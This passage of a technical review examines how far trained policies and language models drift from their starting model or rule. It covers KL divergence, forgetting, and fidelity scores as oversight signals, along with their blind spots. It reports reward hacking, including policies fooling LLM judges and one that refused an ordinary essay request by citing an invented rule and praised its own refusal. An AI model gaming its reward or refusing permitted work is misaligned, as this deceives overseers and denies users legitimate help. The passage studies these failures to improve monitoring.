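In the earlier example, with $r = 0.8$, $G = 1.5$ and a divergence of 4, this gives 0.41 instead of 0.375, a small improvement. The formula also helps with choosing a policy when the true reward is unavailable. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a real overseer can't do. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several assumed values of $r$ and kept the policy with the best worst-case return. Across five tasks, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward.

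Distance from the base policy is less useful when that policy is weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested distance penalties on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and a small tomato-watering game, using base policies that performed poorly. The one for the game, for instance, had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. None of the penalties worked well. Readable starting rules are often weak too, and distance from a weak rule gives little indication of whether the policy has changed for the better.

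Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used the base policy for comparison. Their method runs the trained policy and the base policy, has a judge choose the better of two episodes, and learns a correction to the proxy reward from these choices. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overvalued. In the traffic task, if the judge preferred the episode in which cars merged, the correction would penalise stopping on the ramp. After several rounds, the trained policies outperformed the base policy in all four tasks. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialised network.

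The judge in these experiments was a simulation that used the true reward, with some random errors, to choose between complete episodes. Human judges would be slower and might overlook a harmful detail in a long episode. In the insulin task, performance also eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair.

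## What divergence from the starting model predicts in language models

Few developers record how far a controller has moved from its starting rule, but many record how far a language model has moved from its starting point. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, meaning a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model trains to score well with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as this score minus a penalty for KL divergence from a frozen reference model. Implementations often estimate the penalty at each token as

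$$\beta\big(\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Anyone who trains this way gets a distance measurement at every update.

The reference, though, is another large network that nobody can read as a rule. These experiments can therefore show what a departure from starting behaviour predicts, but not what the loss of a readable explanation predicts. The starting model is also usually competent at many things, so a policy that moves away from it can lose more abilities than one that moves away from a one-line cart rule.

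### Forgetting old abilities

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much forgetting two kinds of training cause. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce supplied answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the successful ones.

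They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To check old abilities, they tested the language models on general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

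Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. As performance on the new task rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

KL divergence accounted for much of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it from the starting model to the trained one, using only prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic curve relating KL to forgetting explained 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.71). The relationship is strong, but the curve's typical error is still about half as large as the spread in forgetting. The $R^2$ also describes finished runs, and forecasting new ones is harder.

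A smaller experiment, ParityMNIST, gave a cleaner result. A small network first learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Runs from both training methods fell on a single curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Other measures of change did worse:

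| What changed between the two networks | $R^2$ for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL, starting network to trained network | 0.96 |
| KL, trained network to starting network | 0.93 |
| Total variation between their outputs | 0.80 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

The best predictor of forgetting is the direction of KL divergence that grows when a policy stops doing something it used to do. This makes sense because forgetting is a loss of earlier abilities.

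The parity task also shows why reinforcement learning moves the network less from its starting point. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the remaining 0.4. The nearest policy that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales "4" and "2" up proportionally, to 0.83 and 0.17. Its KL from the starting network is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. If a teacher labels every such picture "2", a network that learns those labels perfectly is also always correct, but its KL is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the network already gives, so it tends toward the nearer solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 or 1, under simplifying assumptions.

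A test of this explanation used supervised fine-tuning on the perfect labelling closest to the starting model's outputs. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So forgetting depended on how far the trained model ended up from the starting model, and the choice of algorithm mattered because it influenced that distance.

### The choice of prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. A model could answer new prompts almost as before while its answers to old ones change a great deal. They prove a bound that uses the old prompts instead:

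$$\lvert \text{change in old-task reward} \rvert \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}.$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL per token from the old model to the new one, over answers the old model writes to old-task prompts.

With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a $D$ of 0.0001, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. At a $D$ of 0.01, the bound reaches 1, which allows any possible change. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very small shifts or short answers. A large KL on old tasks doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, since it may just word its answers differently.

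Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for the four-billion-parameter model. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Drop in points |
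|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 11 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | 7 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting, but only about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, which supports *RL's Razor* on this point. The penalty on the current task also reduced the drop, perhaps partly because the model learned less. It reduced the drop in the two-billion-parameter model too, from about 12 points to 7, but final accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

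The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Luo and colleagues say *RL's Razor* credits the KL penalty for the reduced forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. They found that KL on new prompts correlates with forgetting across many runs, while the bound limits forgetting given KL on old prompts. Both can be true, and the correlation should weaken when new and old tasks have little in common. Luo and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle how much, because they don't report how well either kind of KL predicted forgetting from run to run.

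A practical reason to use new prompts anyway is that they are at hand, while nobody can list everything a large model could do before training. An overseer who cares about a particular old behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, should keep prompts that test it and measure KL on them.

Safety behaviour can fade in the same way as other abilities. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave five models safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL per token grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in all five models, but larger models kept higher scores before that point. A KL threshold set on a small model could therefore give false alarms on a large one.

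### A cheap trick barely moves the total

Reward hacking is harder to detect by measuring distance from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that KL adds up every change in the model's output regardless of what the change means. They argue that a model can adopt a flattering tone while raising KL very little, and that a reward model that favors flattery will give it a high score.

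Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with praise for the question, and the trained model opens 95% of them that way but otherwise writes as before. The KL for a whole answer is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2.65 \text{ nats}.$$

Over 300 tokens, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token. A model that had picked up a slightly different vocabulary, and so diverged by 0.02 nats per token throughout, would score 6 nats, more than twice as much, even though the change is harmless.

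The theorem in *RL's Razor* implies a further problem when the reward is flawed. Suppose the starting model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and 5% of the time gives a wrong answer that fools the judge. The nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps these correct and wrong answers in the same 1:5 ratio, so five-sixths of its answers are wrong. Its KL from the starting model is $\ln(1/0.06)$, or 2.8 nats. A policy that always answers correctly is at least $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, away. Training that favors nearby solutions will therefore tend to find the policy that hacks the reward.

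Wang and colleagues argue for the flattery claim but don't measure a flattering model's KL. The arithmetic shows that such a hack can have a low KL. Experiments are needed to find out how often real hacks do, and the closest evidence comes from those that used KL as a penalty.

### What KL penalties prevented

Researchers have for years related over-optimisation to KL divergence from the starting model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as a policy trains harder against a reward model, the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that over-optimisation happens even under strict KL limits.

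Two experiments from 2026 tested the KL penalty and got different results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models to get high scores from the small judges. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models reached the top score of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

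Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a penalty helped a great deal. They trained models on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, a policy learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell far below where it started. They also tried a rule that checks the answer, which is much harder to fool. The table gives accuracy on test questions for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters:

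| Training method | Judged by a language model | Checked by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the reward was easy to fool. When the reward was the rule, the penalty brought no gain, and in a smaller model it reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the penalty can significantly reduce reward hacking but limits what the policy can learn.

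These experiments differ in task, judge and length of training, and neither shows why their outcomes differ. One plausible reason is that some hacks diverge further from the starting model than others. In smaller models trained on the same mathematics questions, Ackermann and colleagues saw answers full of brackets and invented formatting tags. Such answers are probably rare in the starting model, so a penalty on divergence from it would be large.

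The gradient penalty in the table steers training away from policies whose reward changes steeply when their parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often exploit such narrow peaks in the reward. In one run without a penalty, the gradient grew sharply as hacking began, which suggests that it may be worth monitoring along with distance from the starting model. They warn that the gradient could be misleading if a flawed reward has a broad, flat peak.

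They also periodically replaced the reference with the current policy while training on a summarisation task, which let the policy move further from its original starting point for the same penalty. For a model with one billion parameters, a trusted reward model scored the resulting summaries above human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% when the reference stayed fixed. One of the three other models they tested gained nothing. Still, a policy with more freedom to leave its starting point did better, so an alarm based on total distance might have stopped a good run.

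Liu and colleagues also describe a hack that KL might catch when a judge doesn't. Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the larger model rated very highly. One of these policies refused a request for an essay on good habits, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and then praised its own refusal. GPT-4.1, judging a separate benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't report this policy's KL, but refusing ordinary requests is a large change for a helpful model. Anyone who saw KL jump and read a few answers would have found the problem.

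### Recovering what the training rewarded

We can't distinguish flattery from better reasoning using only a single measure of a model's distance from its starting point. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to infer what a model learned to pursue by comparing its answers before and after RLHF. Their method needs samples from both models but not the reward used in training.

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the starting model and the trained one.
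2. Show a new network one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to give the trained model's answer the highest score. This score is the recovered reward.
3. Split the score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature then adds to or subtracts from the score.
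4. Take a small set of answers that people have labelled as hacks, and flag the features that contribute unusually much to their scores.

For example, suppose a feature for needless caveats normally adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on the labelled hacks, which is four standard deviations above normal. The method flags any feature that raises the score on hacks and is more than two standard deviations above normal.

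The recovered reward is closely related to KL. If the second step works perfectly, the score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. Averaging the logarithm over the trained model's answers gives exactly the KL divergence between the two models. So KL reduces the change to one average, while IR³ keeps a value for each answer and breaks it into features that a person can inspect.

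Beigi and colleagues tested the recovery with five known reward models. Rank correlations between the recovered and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then tested whether the flagged features could separate hacked answers from normal ones. The scores are AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5:

| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Simple heuristic | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
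| Padding answers to make them longer | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The method flagged 22 features for padded answers. A language model described what each feature responded to, and the descriptions fell into four groups: wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and list-like filler. A developer can act on these descriptions more easily than on a KL divergence of 5 nats.

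The comparison didn't include KL as a detector, so the table doesn't show how much IR³ improves on it. The scores are also for single answers, whereas someone overseeing training has to judge whole checkpoints. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hack it is looking for, so it may miss kinds of hack that nobody has anticipated. Beigi and colleagues present it as an audit for after training, but someone could also run the first two steps on each checkpoint.

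Another of their results shows that models at similar distances can differ greatly in quality. Two models were almost equally far from the RLHF-trained model, with KL divergences of 0.046 and 0.044. One was the starting model, which received a reward of 2.15 and won 18% of comparisons with the RLHF-trained model. The other had learned to imitate the RLHF-trained model's answers, and it received a reward of 3.78 and won 38%.

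### Lessons for rule agreement

KL predicts forgetting fairly well because forgetting is a departure from what the starting model did. Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what the owner wanted, which KL doesn't measure. KL can reveal a hack that requires unusual behaviour, such as refusing ordinary requests, but can easily miss one that the starting model already produced occasionally.

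Rule agreement should share both properties. It is probably most useful for noticing that a policy has lost something the starting rule did well, such as braking near an obstacle. The overseer has to measure agreement in states where that behaviour matters, just as Luo and colleagues measured KL on old prompts. Rule agreement can still miss a hack confined to a few states.

Rule agreement may also predict forgetting somewhat less well than KL does. When two policies always take their preferred action, the average total variation between them is the share of states in which they disagree, or one minus rule agreement. In the ParityMNIST experiment, total variation had an $R^2$ of 0.80, compared with 0.96 for KL. That was one small image task with probabilistic outputs, so the gap may not carry over to a controller. But when a policy outputs probabilities, an overseer has good reason to record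 both rule agreement and KL from a softened copy of the rule.

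## What a high fidelity score can hide

Suppose a small rule picks the same action as the policy in 97% of test states, and a person who has read the rule finds it sensible. It is tempting to conclude that the policy is sensible too. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The test states resemble the ones the policy will meet in use.
2. The disagreements in the other 3% of states are harmless.
3. The person understands the rule.
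4. When the policy and the rule choose the same action, they do so for the same reason, so they will keep agreeing when conditions change.

The same premises apply whether the rule has been refit or is the starting rule, kept frozen. The evidence about them comes from trained networks and simplified copies of those networks, not from policies that began as a readable rule.

### Three disagreements per episode

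A policy acts many times in an episode, so a small rate of disagreement with the rule adds up. If the rule matches the policy with probability 0.97 at each step, and the steps are independent, a 100-step episode contains three disagreements on average and has about a 5% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of containing none.

Real steps aren't independent, because neighbouring states are usually similar. A rule that misdescribes the policy at one step will often misdescribe it at the next. Suppose all the disagreements come from a single situation, such as the cart nearing the end of its track, which arises in 10% of episodes and lasts 30 steps. The overall disagreement rate is still 3%, but 90% of episodes now contain no disagreements. The same rate could also come from exactly three disagreements in every episode, or from 3% of episodes in which the rule and policy disagree at every step. A score of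 97% is therefore compatible with any share of disagreement-free episodes from 0% to 97%.

Clustering affects fewer episodes, but it affects each of them more. One unexpected push often matters little because the next push can correct it, but thirty in a row can take the cart off the track.

### Where the disagreements fall

A simplified copy with a higher fidelity score can still disagree with the policy in more harmful ways. *ReShap* reports two simplified copies of the same lunar-lander policy. A decision tree matched the policy in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, matched in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. The original policy was weak, which probably makes the return percentages look more dramatic, but the more faithful copy clearly landed worse. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning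 using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in Atari games, where one copy with 82.9% fidelity played badly and another with 54.7% played well.

The best reply is that these copies had to play the game themselves, while an overseer uses the rule only to describe the policy, and a wrong description doesn't crash the lander. That is true, but where the description is wrong, nobody has examined what the policy does, and it may be better than what the rule would do or much worse. The overseer has to find the states where the description is wrong.

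Farooq and Iqbal's *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports some of the situations in which its decision trees disagree with the networks they were distilled from. The networks control small teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while capturing targets on a grid. With five drones, the trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1% of test cases. Of those disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% when a drone was within two cells of another, where a wrong move could cause a collision.

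Even with a figure as low as 7%, the tree can still be wrong often when drones are close together. The 7% amounts to about 0.15% of all test cases, so the error rate in close encounters depends on how common they are, which Farooq and Iqbal don't say. If close encounters make up 20% of cases, the tree is wrong in less than 1% of them, but if they make up only 1% of cases, it is wrong in about 15% of them.

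### Familiar data and new data

The hardest premise to check in advance is that test states resemble those the policy will meet in use. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens when this premise is false. They trained small transformers to predict the closing bracket in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each earlier symbol affects the next prediction. They simplified the numbers that attention relies on, keeping only the directions in which those numbers varied most on training examples.

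The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, even with only four directions left. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which limited attention to one earlier symbol, matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. It then did slightly better than the original, which would have led to overestimating the original.

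The same thing happened with computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

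*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why this happens. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly but left the hard one at chance. A simplification keeps what varies most in the data used to make it, which may not be what the network uses in a new situation.

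These experiments simplified the inside of a network instead of fitting a separate rule to a policy. But a distilled tree has a similar weakness, because adding a leaf for a situation that is rare in its training data barely improves the fit.

The gap doesn't always appear. Friedman and colleagues found no discernible loss of agreement on Java code nested more deeply than the training code. Refitting the explanation can also help. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), a fixed explanation of a small network matched it steadily less well as the inputs gradually changed, while an explanation that adapted to the new inputs stayed close. An overseer can adapt an explanation in the same way, but only after collecting some of the new states.

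Fidelity can also hold steady on new data while the network's predictions become much less accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict California house prices using the middle 80% of areas by income, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula explained about 65% of the variation in those predictions for incomes in the training range. This fell to 29% for the lowest incomes, which would have been a useful warning. But it stayed at about 65% for the highest incomes, even though the network's typical error in predicting prices was nearly 80% larger there than in the training range.

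### A different meaning of fidelity

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports that fidelity fell by 9.1% as data changed over time, but its fidelity score does not measure how often a rule agrees with a model.

The model is an isolation forest, a collection of random trees that gives a high anomaly score to transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. An explanation lists the inputs that contributed most to one transaction's score. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaces the top five inputs with their median values from the training data and records how much the score changes. A large change suggests that the model used the inputs listed in the explanation.

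Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested it on four later periods. More than half of the inputs had shifted in each period, but their relationship to fraud had not detectably changed. For the fixed model, replacing the top five inputs changed the score by 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last. This drop may not mean the explanations became less accurate, because the model's scores also came to depend on a wider spread of inputs, so any five would account for less.

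The more useful result for an overseer is that old explanations were still informative about new models, but fresh ones were consistently better, which supports refitting at every checkpoint. When Ozechi retrained the forest on more recent data, the inputs named by the original model's explanations changed the new model's score 72–77% as much as the inputs named by fresh explanations. The shortfall didn't grow over the four periods. The study covers one data set and one kind of model. Fraud detection also got worse over the same periods, so fidelity gave no warning that ordinary monitoring would have missed.

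### Whether anyone can read the rule

The drone trees chose the same action as their networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out cases for teams of five, and 96.8% for teams of seven. But the trees are up to 15 tests deep, and each has about 1,800 internal nodes and as many leaves.

Following one decision in such a tree is manageable, since it takes at most 15 tests, many of them on understandable quantities such as the distance to the nearest target. But reading the whole tree at ten seconds per test would take five hours, and few people would remember how it began by the time they finished. Kohler and colleagues cite Lipton's argument that a compact neural network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

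Making the trees smaller lowers their fidelity. At a depth of 10, the drone trees scored 91.2%, and a tree of that depth can still have 1,024 leaves. Farooq and Iqbal reply that nobody has to read the full tree, because an auditor can trace only the paths to the leaves where collisions are likely, which gives a subtree of 8 to 15 nodes. This is a sensible way to investigate a known hazard, but it won't help with one that nobody has thought to trace.

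The tree shown to readers can also differ from the one that was scored. *ReShap* prints trees that stop after three tests to keep them legible, but its fidelity scores are for the full trees. Its Atari trees also test unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so a person can check whether "feature 13" is above 0.81 but can't tell whether that is a sensible reason to move left.

### What a proof about the tree covers

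Large trees are still useful for formal verification, in which a program checks whether a system satisfies a precisely stated property, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1%". Unlike a simulation, which samples some of the possible runs, the program works through every state a model of the system can reach. Doing this directly for a team of neural networks is usually impractical, so Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model the verification program PRISM can check.

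Even then, five drones moving at once would have created too many combinations to check. The researchers instead checked each pair of drones separately and added up the ten collision probabilities, which gave an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of any collision. The model met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets in only 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%.

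This result applies to the model, which differs from the tree as well as the network. The model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, to allow for leaves that don't fit perfectly, and it represents the drones outside each pair with statistics from recorded runs. To connect the result to the network, Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

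Here $p$ is the probability of a collision, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement. The bound assumes that any disagreement could cause a collision. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.021, the upper bound on the network's collision probability is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The bound guarantees a collision probability below 1% only if the disagreement rate is under 0.0035%, or about one step in 29,000. Even a perfect score on 20,000 independent test cases would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.015%, which is about four times that limit.

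Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless in practice and rely on simulation instead. Over 10,000 episodes, the networks collided in 0.2%, close to the model's 0.3%. The networks and the model differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each safety property compared. They differed more in how often they captured all the targets, with 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the model.

So the evidence that the networks rarely collide comes from the simulation, and the proof adds less than it first appears to. The proof's main advantage is that PRISM can repeat the check for other starting positions using the same tree. The published figures assume random starting positions, and drones that start in clusters could be in more danger. But the tree's fidelity could also be lower for clustered starts, so someone would have to measure it again for those starts before applying the new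 result to the networks.

This difficulty does not arise if the policy in use is itself a tree, as with the directly trained trees described earlier. A proof about the tree is then a proof about the policy, although it still depends on an accurate model of the world.

### The same action for a different reason

In Pong, each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle's position is a good guide to where the ball is. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained players can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A network trained in the usual way scored well, and maps of which parts of the screen influenced its moves looked sensible. When the researchers hid the opponent, the network couldn't catch the ball.

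The rule "move toward the ball" could have matched this network's actions in nearly every ordinary state and still been the wrong explanation, and no test on ordinary games would have revealed that. Delfosse and colleagues exposed the problem by building players that choose actions from named relations, such as the distance between two objects. They corrected it by removing the relations that involved the opponent's position.

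Even policies that agree perfectly can rely on different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert, each starting from different random weights. They used formal verification to find networks that took the same action in every state they could reach, and some of these networks still relied on different inputs. When they changed the environment, a combination of the networks was more robust than a single one, so the networks could not all have continued to act alike.

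An overseer could reply that a policy's reasons don't matter while it stays in the conditions where someone has tested it, since two networks that act identically in every state they can reach are equally safe there. That argument is good for a machine in a closed factory cell but weak for a delivery robot, because the robot will encounter new streets.

The premise's plausibility also depends on how the policy began. A network compiled from a rule computes its actions as the rule describes, at least before training changes it. A network that learned to imitate the rule may have found another way to produce the same actions, as Gross and colleagues' networks did. High agreement at the first checkpoint is therefore better evidence of why a network acts as it does if the network was compiled than if it learned by imitation.

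Reading a policy's reasons can reveal a problem before it causes a failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a directly trained tree that reached the goal in a small grid world. The tests at its nodes showed that it had learned moves suited to that exact layout rather than a general way to reach the goal. Training on varied layouts fixed this, and the new tree was still readable. If the tree had been distilled from another policy, the reader couldn't have been sure whether the flaw was in that policy or in the copy.

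### When training rewards fidelity

A developer who wants high fidelity may reward it during training. The policy may then become simpler everywhere, which would be an improvement, or it may learn to match the rule in the states used for scoring and behave differently elsewhere. The score rises in both cases, so it no longer helps distinguish them.

Selecting a policy by its fidelity score has a milder version of the same effect. A developer who trains twenty policies and keeps the one with the highest fidelity will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck. The remedy in both cases is to keep some test states, and preferably a different kind of measure, out of training and selection. Once a developer changes the policy in response to the held-out results, they need new test states.

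### Checks to run alongside the score

**Stress-test states** address unfamiliar conditions and mistaken reasons. Besides collecting rare and dangerous states, an overseer can separately vary inputs that normally change together, as Delfosse and colleagues did by hiding the opponent. If a cart usually leans and drifts in the same direction, the test set should include states where it leans one way and drifts the other.

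The altered states have to be possible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to records from a census data set, a common way to generate test cases for explanations. About 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative age or capital gain. Preserving the correlations between inputs didn't help. Generating states in a simulator that enforces the physics is safer, because disagreement in an impossible state may not matter.

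**Value-weighted errors**, such as the lost value described earlier, show whether the disagreements are harmless. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) evaluates distilled copies in a similar way, and *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trains them with a similar weighting. The largest losses are worth listing separately. If 29 of 30 disagreements each lose less than a point and the other loses 400, the average loss is about 14, which is far from every individual loss.

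Worst-region reports show clusters of errors that the overall score hides. In one of Burger's experiments, simple models imitated a network around 50 chosen points. Their average squared error was 0.054 over the whole area and 0.109 close to the points they were meant to explain. Compared with a constant prediction, the models reduced the error by 74% overall but by only 26% close to those points. This baseline is also useful for policies, especially in regions where one action dominates.

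Regions with few test states can score low by chance. If the true agreement is 97% in each of 50 regions, and each has 20 independent test states, there is about a 65% chance that at least one region will score 85% or lower. The overseer should collect more states from the worst regions before drawing conclusions.

Human prediction tests check whether people understand the rule. *ReShap* includes a study in which 50 people saw four Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree, and had to work out the action. The researchers marked the answers against the tree's output, which tests whether people can follow the tree. They would need to mark the answers against the policy's action as well to test whether the tree helps people understand the policy.

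The two scores can differ. If people apply a rule correctly 90% of the time, and the rule matches the policy 97% of the time, they will predict the policy correctly only about 87% of the time. The test should include stress-test states and a comparison group that hasn't seen the rule. If that group predicts the policy just as well, the readers learned nothing from the rule that they couldn't have guessed.

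## What to do when the policy has left the rule

If an alarm has lasted for several checkpoints and the overseer has ruled out noise and fitting errors, the policy has left its rule. The overseer then has five main choices, and which one to take depends mainly on how well the policy now does on the true reward.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The earlier version does better on the true reward, including in rare and dangerous states | Loses everything the policy has learned since |
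| Penalise further distance | The reference already behaves acceptably, and harm grows as the policy moves away from it | Limits improvement, and someone has to tune the penalty |
| Project the policy back into a readable form | A short rule keeps nearly all of the policy's true reward | Loses skills that no short rule can express |
| Accept a revised rule as the new reference | A person has read the change, and the revised rule does at least as well on the true reward | Takes review time, and repeated approvals can hide a large total change |
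| Continue with other safeguards | True outcomes are good, but no short rule fits | Nobody can read the policy, so safety depends on testing and monitoring |

### Going back, holding on or carrying on

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest way to stop harm, but it doesn't remove the cause. If a car learned to stop on the ramp because the proxy reward favours average speed, more training on that reward will probably teach it to stop there again. Someone has to either fix the reward before training resumes or keep the earlier checkpoint as the final policy. The earlier checkpoint also needs to be tested on fresh episodes.

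A distance penalty makes sense only if the reference is worth staying near. Holding a cart-pole policy close to the one-line rule would make it keep dropping the pole. Even with a good reference, a penalty that is too strong can make the policy worse, as in the insulin experiments.

For a task as complicated as StarCraft II, the best option may be to keep using the policy without a readable rule. Engineers can then cap the size of each action, or return control to the starting rule when the policy enters untested states. The second safeguard works only if the rule can recover from those states. For example, a rule that balances a nearly upright pole may fail at the steep angles a new policy reaches.

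### Projecting the policy back into a program

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a developer can turn the policy back into a readable rule at regular intervals. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, built this into training with a method called PROPEL:

1. Begin with a readable program $\pi$, such as a hand-written controller.
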